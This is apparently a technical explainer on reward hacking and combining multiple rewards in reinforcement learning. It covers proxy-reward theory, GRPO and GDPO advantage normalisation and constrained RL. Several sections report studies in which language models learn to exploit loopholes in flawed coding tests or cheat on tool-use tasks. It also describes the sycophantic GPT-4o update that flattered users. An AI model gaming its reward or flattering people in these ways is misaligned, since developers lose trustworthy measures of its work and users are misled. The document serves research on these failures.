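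Checking whether a proxy reward correlates with the true reward can miss a bad proxy. In most cases Pan and colleagues studied, the two correlated strongly and positively, even in agents whose true reward had fallen. The correlation was lower after training than near the start, but still high. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they report in detail performed close to chance on at least one task.

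### Why almost any error leaves room for harm

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when increasing a proxy reward could reduce the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other, and *unhackable* if no such change exists.

A pair of rewards is unhackable if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that every policy has the same return under it, or if the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. Doubling every weight or adding a potential-based hint gives an equivalent reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that every other pair is hackable if the agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities.

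Expected return is a linear function of how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Each of these visit counts is multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, and the results are added. A policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and a reward function defines a direction in which return increases. Similarly, if a compass points slightly east of north, a walker who heads almost due east, but slightly south, moves forward according to the compass while getting further from the north. Unless two reward functions define exactly the same direction, some step increases return under one and decreases it under the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities by any small amount can take such a step.

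Even a tiny error in the robot's step penalty is enough. For example, the designer might set k to 0.41 when the right value is 0.4. We can then compare the short route with a policy that chooses randomly at the start of the episode, with a 99.2% chance of taking the safe route and a 0.8% chance of standing still for the whole episode.

| Policy | Return at k = 0.41 | Intended return (k = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
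| 99.2% safe route, 0.8% standing still | 5.525 | 5.632 |
| Short route | 5.540 | 5.600 |

Changing from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the intended one, so the pair is hackable. (This robot sticks to its first random choice. Skalse and colleagues give a separate proof for policies that choose afresh at every step.)

It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still contain small changes in every direction.

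A finite set of policies is different because the agent can't make arbitrarily small changes. If the robot could choose only between the four simple policies from the first section, their ranking would be the same for every k from about 0.102 to just under 0.5, with the safe route first and standing still last. At exactly 0.5, the safe and short routes tie. The reward with k = 0.5 isn't equivalent to the intended one, but the two rewards are still unhackable because no two policies have swapped places. Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial reward of this kind exists for any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts. They prove this by gradually changing the reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places.

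### Dropping or reweighting one term

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the risk of simplifying a reward with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable |

In the second row, the proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the other two are worth twice as much. In the last row, the proxy gives more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5. Omitting one small term can be safe, but several omitted terms may together outweigh a term that remains.

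The delivery robot example shows that deleting a reward term can do harm even if the best policy stays the same. With k = 0.4 and c = 10, the intended return is −10.4 for going over the drop and −40 for standing still. Without the step penalty, these returns become −10 and 0, and the safe route is still best, at 10. But an agent early in training that switches from going over the drop to standing still gains 10 under this proxy reward and loses 29.6 under the intended one. If it stops exploring at that point, it will keep standing still and the harm will be permanent.

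Deleting the crash penalty instead does change the best policy, as described earlier, so even a perfectly trained robot takes the dangerous route.

### Whether training finds the harmful change

The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but it doesn't show that an agent will make that change. A robot trained at k = 0.41 has no reason to switch from the safe route, which returns 5.9 in training, to the short one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that a looser definition could ignore small losses or count only changes that training is likely to produce.

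The definition also treats a policy with high true reward and low proxy reward the same as one with low true reward and high proxy reward. A complicated policy of the first kind makes a pair of reward functions hackable, but an agent is unlikely to find it while improving the proxy. A simple one is more worrying because an agent may learn it early. The designer then sees good behaviour, trusts the proxy and continues training, which lowers the true reward.

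Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose defining reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy yields less true reward than the base policy. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time when people drive normally, but not when cars park on the ramp.

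This suggests keeping the agent close to the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

change in true reward ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and P is the gain in average proxy reward. D is the χ² divergence, which measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each action in each state. Both rewards are in standard deviations under the base policy, and the formula applies only if the agent does nothing that the base policy never does.

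Suppose r is 0.8. If one agent gains 0.5 in proxy reward and its D is 0.5, its true reward rises by at least 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. If a second agent gains 1 but its D is 2, the lower bound on its change in true reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4. The second agent gains twice as much proxy reward, but its true reward may have fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this kind of limit in traffic, COVID and insulin simulations and in training a language model from human feedback. In all of them, penalising changes in how often the agent visited each state led to a higher true reward than the standard penalty on changes in its action probabilities. However, the approach needs a decent base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that if the base policy is poor, a strict limit keeps the agent close to it, while a loose one lets the agent exploit the proxy again.

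### Longer training and larger models

Recent experiments support the 2022 results more clearly on training length than on model size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to write programs, rewarding it for passing an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. The model's score on these tests rose to 0.86, but its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

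This collapse had warning signs. Beigi and colleagues regularly asked the model whether a given program was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and why. Before it cheated often, the model got better at judging correctness, then at predicting the test results, and finally at reasoning about loopholes. When training switched to the complete tests, cheating fell but the ability remained, and cheating quickly resumed once training went back to the flawed tests. Pan and colleagues had found little warning of the sudden shifts in their agents, but they couldn't question those agents this way.

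Longer training doesn't always reveal a serious flaw in the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated human preferences to correct the flawed rewards in several of the 2022 simulations. Training for longer on the corrected rewards gave equal or better results in the traffic and COVID tasks, but eventually gave worse results in the insulin task.

Evidence on model size is mixed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of four sizes on safety questions about images, with a reward based only on the outcome, and found that larger models exploited the reward less.

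| Parameters | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

A reward that also depended on the answer's content reduced the largest model's cheating rate to 11.9%. Increasing model size and improving the reward both reduced cheating, but neither eliminated it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found both benefit and harm when it trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using a weak verifier to check each answer against a list of criteria. All three models reached similar training scores, and a more reliable reference panel scored the larger ones higher. But among the criteria that the verifier newly credited during training, the share that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for every size. The panel's scores peaked before the end of training, then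 fell by less than 2%.

One likely reason for the difference from 2022 is that a larger language model starts training better able to do the real task, so it can earn reward with less exploitation of the reward's flaws. Pan and colleagues' larger networks did not start with this advantage. The delivery robot's 5% crash rate has a similar effect because it makes the route that the flawed reward favours a good choice anyway.

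Comparisons between finished models can't settle the question, because the models usually differ in more than size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against inferring an effect of scale from them. It considers comparisons within one model family more informative, and cites a test of DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. V3 exploited flaws in tool-use tasks at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero at 13.9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) calls its comparison of such related models strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more cheating, while the survey calls it only suggestive. Size is an unlikely explanation because the two models have the same origin, but a single pair can't separate the effect of a flawed reward from that of greater general skill.

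## What happens when language models are trained on several rewards at once?

A language model writes its answers one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, its policy is the rule for choosing the next token, and each answer is an episode. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. Developers often build it from several of these terms:

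- Correctness, which a program can check by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests on code.
- Format, such as a reward of 1 for putting every required part in the right order.
- Length, such as a reward for staying under a limit.
- Human preference, which usually comes from a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers.
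- Safety, which comes from another reward model or from written rules.
- A penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually a small multiple of the KL divergence between the two models.

The drift penalty keeps the model close to a base policy. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which describes a system that suggests further edits to an image, combines this penalty with five rewards, including one for the length of the suggestions and one for their variety.

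### Scoring answers against one another

Many developers train these models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16. GRPO adds up the weighted rewards of each answer and calculates its advantage as

A = (answer's total − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. If four answers have totals of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.58, so the advantages are 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. If all four totals are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

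Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a weight. Suppose GRPO trains the delivery robot on four runs that all deliver, two in 10 steps and two in 12. With a step penalty of k = 0.1, the returns are 9, 9, 8.8 and 8.8, and the advantages are again 0.87 and −0.87. With k = 0.001, the returns differ by only 0.002, but the advantages are the same. The weight on a term has an effect only if another term also varies within the group.

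*APR* (2026) describes this problem in language models. When every answer to an easy question is correct and only the lengths differ, the weight on the length penalty hardly matters. Its remedy is to train only on questions that have received both right and wrong answers. Small differences in reward also make learning noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates, and this bound rises as reward variance shrinks.

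*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case in which researchers added a small prediction reward to each step of an agent's task. The reward's contributions cancelled over a run, as in potential-based shaping, so it could change the return only slightly. But their software normalised the rewards of individual steps, which amplified this small signal into advantages as large as 9. Performance fell to 1% or less at all three weights they tried, which covered a tenfold range. The guarantee for potential-based shaping applies to returns, which the algorithm was no longer comparing.

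### Two successes that count as one

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, January 2026) describes another problem with normalising the total reward. Suppose a question has two answers, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, such as correctness and format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same and the second success adds nothing to the learning signal.

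Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ,

where Aₖ is the answer's advantage on reward k alone. GDPO then normalises these sums across all the questions in the training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this last step, some runs failed to converge. The table leaves it out and gives both rewards a weight of 1.

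| First answer's rewards | Second answer's rewards | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A simpler remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as some developers already do. This gives advantages of ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. The NVIDIA team objects that, in larger groups, this method produces only slightly more distinct advantage values than GRPO, while GDPO produces many more. But more distinct values aren't necessarily better, since random noise would also produce them.

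One of the paper's examples is wrong. In it, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1. GRPO learns nothing from them, and the paper claims that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. But under GDPO the first reward's advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 and the second's are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so with equal weights each answer's two advantages add up to 0.

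GDPO also changes the relative weights of the rewards. GRPO always ranks the answers to a question by their weighted totals, so it keeps the designer's relative weights within each group. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, so a reward that varies little gains influence. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effective weight on reward k becomes wₖ/σₖ, where wₖ is the designer's weight and σₖ is the reward's standard deviation among the answers to that question. With yes-or-no rewards and groups of four, σₖ is always 0.50 or 0.58 when it isn't zero, so the division has little effect on the relative weights. It matters more in larger groups and for rewards that can take many values.

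### Tool calling

In the first experiments, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models to call tools, which means writing requests that other software can carry out. They used two versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and 4,000 training examples. They trained each model five times with each method. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched a reference.

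On a standard set of tool-calling tests, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 17.9% before training to 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. The share of its answers in the correct format rose from 4.7% to 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. The larger model reached 39.2% accuracy with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO, and the two methods did almost equally well on format. When the researchers removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the smaller model learned to call tools about as accurately but never used the correct format.

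GDPO's advantage may come from giving the correctness and format rewards more equal influence, rather than from preserving the distinctions that GRPO loses. The correctness reward covers a range six times as wide as the format reward's, which gives it more influence under GRPO. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

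### Short answers before correct ones

In the mathematics experiments, the NVIDIA team trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 answers per problem. Each answer received a reward of 1 for being correct and 1 for using no more than 4,000 tokens.

DeepSeek-R1-1.5B learned to keep its answers short much more easily than it learned mathematics. With both GRPO and GDPO, it earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more with GDPO than with GRPO. After about 400 steps with GRPO, correctness began to fall again and the longest answers grew longer.

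The table gives the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Each cell shows the accuracy, followed by the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

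Both methods made the answers far shorter, but all three models were less accurate on AIME after training than before. The paper claims that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. Across the three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, GRPO in four, and one was a tie. GDPO kept more answers within the length limit in all 15.

A designer who wants more accuracy might reduce the weight on length. The team tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the correctness weight at 1. On AIME, the share of GRPO's answers over the length limit was 2.1%, 2.5% and 2.3% at length weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25, to 4.9%. GDPO's share was 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9% at the same four weights. GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose steadily from 50.2% to 53.3% as the length weight fell, but more than 95% of answers stayed within the limit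 at every weight with both methods.

The researchers attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. Normalisation may also have contributed. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers are correct, and only one of the 16, a correct answer, is over the length limit. Under GDPO, that answer's correctness advantage is 0.97. The length reward hardly varies, so its standard deviation is only 0.25 and the long answer's length advantage is −0.94/0.25 = −3.75. The table shows the weighted sums before the batch step.

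| Length reward goes to | Length weight | Long, correct answer | Short, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 1 | −2.78 | −0.72 |
| Any short answer | 0.5 | −0.91 | −0.84 |
| Any short answer | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.91 |
| Short, correct answers only | 1 | 0.11 | −1.82 |

At a brevity weight of 0.5, correctness counts twice as much as brevity, yet GDPO still discourages the long, correct answer more than a short, wrong one. This stops only when the weight is lowered to 0.25. The exact threshold depends on how many answers are correct and how many are long, but a rare failure on an easy reward can outweigh a success on a hard one.

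GRPO has a similar threshold, although it ranks the two answers correctly. The long answer's total reward is 1 and the group's average is 0.5 + 0.94w, where w is the length weight. GRPO therefore discourages the long, correct answer whenever w is above about 0.53. *SmartThinker* (2026) proposes changing the weight during training so that no correct answer receives a negative advantage. Its largest safe weight is proportional to the share of wrong answers, so the length penalty must be close to zero on easy questions.

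### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

The NVIDIA team had more success when it gave the length reward only to correct answers. Correctness dipped only slightly early in training.

The table gives DeepSeek-R1-7B's average accuracy on the five tests, followed by the share of answers over the limit. Before training, accuracy averaged 68.0% and the share of answers over the limit averaged 54.2%.

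| Length reward goes to | Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 1 | 68.3%, 0.9% | 68.8%, 0.2% |
| Any short answer | 0.25 | 68.8%, 2.1% | 69.3%, 1.6% |
| Short, correct answers only | 1 | 68.3%, 10.7% | 70.4%, 4.9% |
| Short, correct answers only | 0.25 | 70.6%, 20.2% | 71.2%, 13.8% |

The conditioned reward allowed more long answers and, with GDPO, improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points at a weight of 1. On AIME, GDPO reached 57.7%, compared with 55.4% for the starting model. The weights also became more useful, because lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long answers.

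Liu and colleagues' claim that the looser limit did not raise GRPO's accuracy is true only at a weight of 1. At the three lower weights, GRPO's average accuracy was between 70.0% and 70.6%, so conditioning the reward helped both methods. GDPO still had higher accuracy and fewer long answers than GRPO at every weight.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. When they used one reward for passing tests and another for being both short and fully correct, GDPO had a higher pass rate than GRPO on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. They then added a third reward for code that ran without errors. GDPO's programs contained fewer bugs than GRPO's and its answers were less often too long, but the two methods' pass rates were now almost equal. GDPO's pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1% on one test set. Adding a reward can therefore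 improve what it measures while worsening something the designer values more.

### What other teams found

GDPO's developers ran all of these tests themselves, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so results from other teams matter. Two other teams compared GDPO with GRPO while proposing alternatives to both. In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who worked mainly at Alibaba, trained models to call tools, with a length reward that favoured longer reasoning. They ran five evaluations for each result. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) combined seven rewards for writing code, including ones for valid syntax, passing every test and running quickly. The table gives each team's main accuracy measure.

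| Test | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, two rewards (Alibaba) | 1.5 billion | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| | 3 billion | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| | 8 billion | 57.1% | 55.4% |
| Tool calling, three rewards (Alibaba) | 1.5 billion | 47.8% | 55.3% |
| | 3 billion | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| | 8 billion | 56.9% | 60.7% |
| Coding, seven rewards (Hu and colleagues) | 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% |
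| | 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |

GDPO was clearly ahead in only three of the ten comparisons. The largest difference, 7.5 points, is also uncertain, because GRPO's results in that test had a standard deviation of 8 points.

The most favourable outside result for GDPO comes from *QueryAgent-R1* (2026), which used three rewards to train a system that recommends shopping searches. GDPO reached a consistency score of about 0.12, twice GRPO's, and also did better on the other two measures. Together, these results suggest that GDPO is worth trying but isn't reliably better.

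Verma, whose search agent appeared earlier, describes four failed runs in *What Broke & Why*. He normalised five rewards separately, or used variants of that idea, and none of the runs matched his earlier one with a single combined reward. He called his method GDPO, but notes that it differs from NVIDIA's method of the same name. One run ran out of memory, he didn't measure the best scores of two others, and the earlier run also used a different method of keeping training stable. The failed runs are therefore weak evidence against NVIDIA's method.

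Verma thinks correlations between the rewards made their advantages cancel. But positively correlated advantages reinforce each other, so correlation alone can't explain the cancelling. It probably came from rewards that opposed each other. For example, a search agent that searches thoroughly may answer better but also receives a larger cost penalty.

Olaleye and colleagues analyse a different problem, which arises when rewards are positively correlated. If rewards for accuracy, format and length rise and fall together, adding their normalised advantages counts the shared part several times. In their tool-calling runs, this overlap accounted for an estimated 34% of the variance of a simple normalised sum with two rewards and 57% with four. Much of the correlation was deliberate, since the other rewards were zero unless the answer was at least partly accurate.

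Their method removes the correlation before applying the weights, but this can reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the smaller one gets a negative effective weight whenever their correlation exceeds

2ab/(a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics test with these weights, correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98. The method then discouraged the required format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool calling with three rewards, the method reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, but its accuracy on new questions was slightly lower.

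The other competing methods change different parts of the calculation. GD²PO ignores answers whose rewards conflict too much, such as a correct answer that is too long. This prevents opposing advantages from cancelling out, but it also discards examples of the trade-off the designer wants the model to learn. CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's ranking of the answers and changes only the divisor used to compute their advantages, so it affects how much the model learns from one question compared with another. Its average coding score was 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO's.

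Each rival method did well in its own developers' main tests, which is a reason for caution. The Alibaba team found GD²PO more accurate than GRPO. But *GPDPO* (2026), which proposes another method, reports a late-training correctness reward of 1.40 for GD²PO, 1.42 for GRPO and 1.63 for its own method. No team without a method of its own has yet compared them all in a single test.

### Combining preference and safety scores

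A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but scores for helpfulness and safety usually come from reward models. These models learn only which of two answers people prefer, so their scores have no natural zero or unit, and a score of 4 for helpfulness can't be compared directly with a score of 4 for safety.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu and colleagues (2024) replaced part of the safety judgement with simple rules. A language model estimates whether a reply has certain properties, such as refusing a request or sounding judgmental. The method multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results to the score from a helpfulness reward model. The researchers fitted the weights rather than choosing them by hand, so that the combined score ranked good replies above flawed ones. Fitting accounts for the scale of the helpfulness score, but the ranking still depends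 on the rules and the examples used for fitting.

The transformed rewards described earlier, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, deal with scale by comparing each score with a reference:

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r is the reward model's score, r_ref is the reference score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The value of σ can be read as the probability that the answer is better than the reference. Adding two such logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability that the answer is better on both counts, if the two judgements are independent.

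Suppose one reply scores 4 above the reference for helpfulness and 4 below it for safety, while another matches the reference on both. A plain sum gives both replies 0, but the transformed sum is −4.04 for the unbalanced reply and −1.39 for the balanced one. Raising the unbalanced reply's helpfulness score by another 4 points would add only 0.02, so the model gains little by raising a score that is already high. Separate normalisation, by contrast, rewards a reply for beating the rest of its group even when the whole group is already good enough.

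The Alibaba team also tested GRPO and GDPO on a usefulness score and a harmlessness score. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the overall averages were almost identical, at 5.756 and 5.760. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached 5.425 and GDPO 5.600. The two scores continued to conflict throughout training, whereas the conflicts in tool calling often faded. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so the results don't show whether people would find the answers more helpful or safer.

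### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how an added preference reward can go wrong in a product. OpenAI said on 2 May 2025 that it trains its models on many reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written guidelines and popular with users. It acknowledged that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

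As described earlier, OpenAI believed that the new reward based on user ratings helped weaken its main reward signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

A new reward can weaken an old one without changing it. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The main reward favours honesty by 0.3 and the ratings favour flattery by 0.6. The flattering reply therefore wins once the weight on ratings exceeds 0.5, even though the main reward still prefers the honest one. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its own.)

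OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By the 27th it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the system prompt. It began rolling back to the previous version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

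Outsiders can't verify this explanation from what OpenAI published. The company called it an early assessment and didn't identify the main reward signal, give any reward weights, or report training runs that left out one change at a time. So the ratings may have caused most of the problem or only a small part of it. OpenAI also said that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

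The tests before release were poorly suited to catching a fault in the ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because a small trial with users had gone well. OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in such trials. If users rate flattery highly, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in training and in the trial.

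## What can replace a fixed weighted sum?

With a fixed weighted sum, the designer has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another before seeing what the agent will do. Designers can instead set a limit, rank the goals, train for many weights at once or change the weights during training.

### A limit in place of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps some costs out of the reward. The agent solves

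maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit.

Suppose the delivery robot has a step penalty of k = 0.6 and no crash penalty, but the designer will accept crashes on at most 5% of runs. The safe route returns 10 − 6 = 4 and never crashes. The short route returns 9 − 3.6 = 5.4 and crashes on 10% of runs, which breaks the limit. The best policy takes each route half the time, so it crashes on 5% of runs and returns 4.7 on average.

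To find such a policy, most algorithms subtract the cost from the return after multiplying it by a number λ, the *multiplier*, and adjust λ as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured crash rate − 0.05)).

The multiplier λ rises when the robot crashes too often and falls when it crashes less often than the limit allows. With λ included, the short route is worth 5.4 − 0.1λ and the safe route is worth 4, so the two tie at λ = 14. If α is 20 and λ starts at 0, the robot takes the short route and λ rises by 1 after each round of training. Once λ passes 14, the robot switches to the safe route until λ falls back below 14, so λ stays near 14 and the robot keeps alternating between the routes.

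The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. In the yard, raising the limit on crash probability from 5% to 6% lets the robot take the short route on 60% of runs, which raises its return from 4.7 to 4.84. This gain of 0.14 is 14 times the 0.01 increase in crash probability, so the multiplier should be 14.

### Is it only an automatic weight?

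At any moment, the robot is still learning from a weighted sum in which the multiplier λ is the crash penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints over fixed penalties but point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which λ never changes.

Still, no fixed penalty would have produced the 5% policy. With a crash penalty of 13.9, the robot should always take the short route, and with 14.1 it should always take the safe one. At exactly 14, every mixture of the two routes returns 4, so only the limit singles out the mixture that crashes on 5% of runs.

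In practice, a limit is also easier to justify than a penalty. A customer can understand a 5% crash rate, argue about it and check it after training, but a crash penalty of 14 means little to anyone. The penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. If the designer raises k from 0.6 to 1, the crash penalty at which the routes tie rises from 14 to 30, while the limit stays at 5%. Ramirez and colleagues add that a designer can quietly relax a requirement by lowering a penalty weight and calling it tuning, whereas anyone can see that a higher limit is a weaker requirement.

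The paper's main tuning experiment used a classifier, not a reinforcement learning agent. The classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit that target, but 15 of 20 values of α did. The classifier with the multiplier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. As the paper acknowledges, a finer search might well have found a good penalty weight, so the result is about tuning effort. Each run with a multiplier took only about 2 to 5% longer.

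A limit is a poor choice when people know the exchange rate. If a crash does 10 units of harm, the short route is worth 4.4 at k = 0.6 and the half-and-half policy is worth 4.7 − 0.5 = 4.2, so the limit has made the robot too careful. In other cases a limit makes a robot too careless, because a robot that already meets the limit gains nothing by crashing less. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences, where a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable would be artificial.

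Constraints can't express every goal either. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) trained Tachyon 3, a robot with six wheels on telescopic legs, to stand up using only constraints, and the training process set all the weights. The paper acknowledges that this method would be awkward for a goal such as walking as fast as possible, which has no natural threshold.

### Breaking the limit during training

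The basic multiplier method is designed to satisfy the limit by the end of training, and it can exceed the limit many times before then. If each round in the yard lasts 100 runs, the robot's 14 rounds on the short route produce about 140 crashes, twice as many as the limit allows. A larger α would raise the multiplier λ sooner. But a real policy takes time to respond, so λ can keep rising after the policy has begun to improve, which makes the agent far too cautious.

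Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a method from control engineering. The usual multiplier update responds only to the accumulated excess cost. Theirs also responds to the present excess and to how fast the cost is changing, which damps the swings. They reported better results on a standard set of safety tasks, but *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary multiplier in its own tests, even after a lot of tuning. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider the evidence on automatic updates limited, although performance depends crucially on the multiplier.

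Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every intermediate policy close to the cost limit. Their algorithm, CPO, calculates a new multiplier from scratch at each update. It uses recent experience to predict how a small change of policy would affect the reward and the cost. It then picks the change that most improves the predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. If no small change meets the limit, it takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost.

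The paper proves that a policy's cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the largest KL divergence the update allows and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can change the expected future cost in any one state. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm adds further approximations.

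Its experiments were more encouraging. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a fixed penalty of 1, it collected reward and ran up enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept the cost low and never learned to earn any reward. CPO held the cost near the limit. (The only other penalty tested was 50, so a value between 1 and 5 might have worked.)

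An ordinary multiplier did reasonably well on the same task until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than λ. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in two simpler tasks but could substantially reduce the reward.

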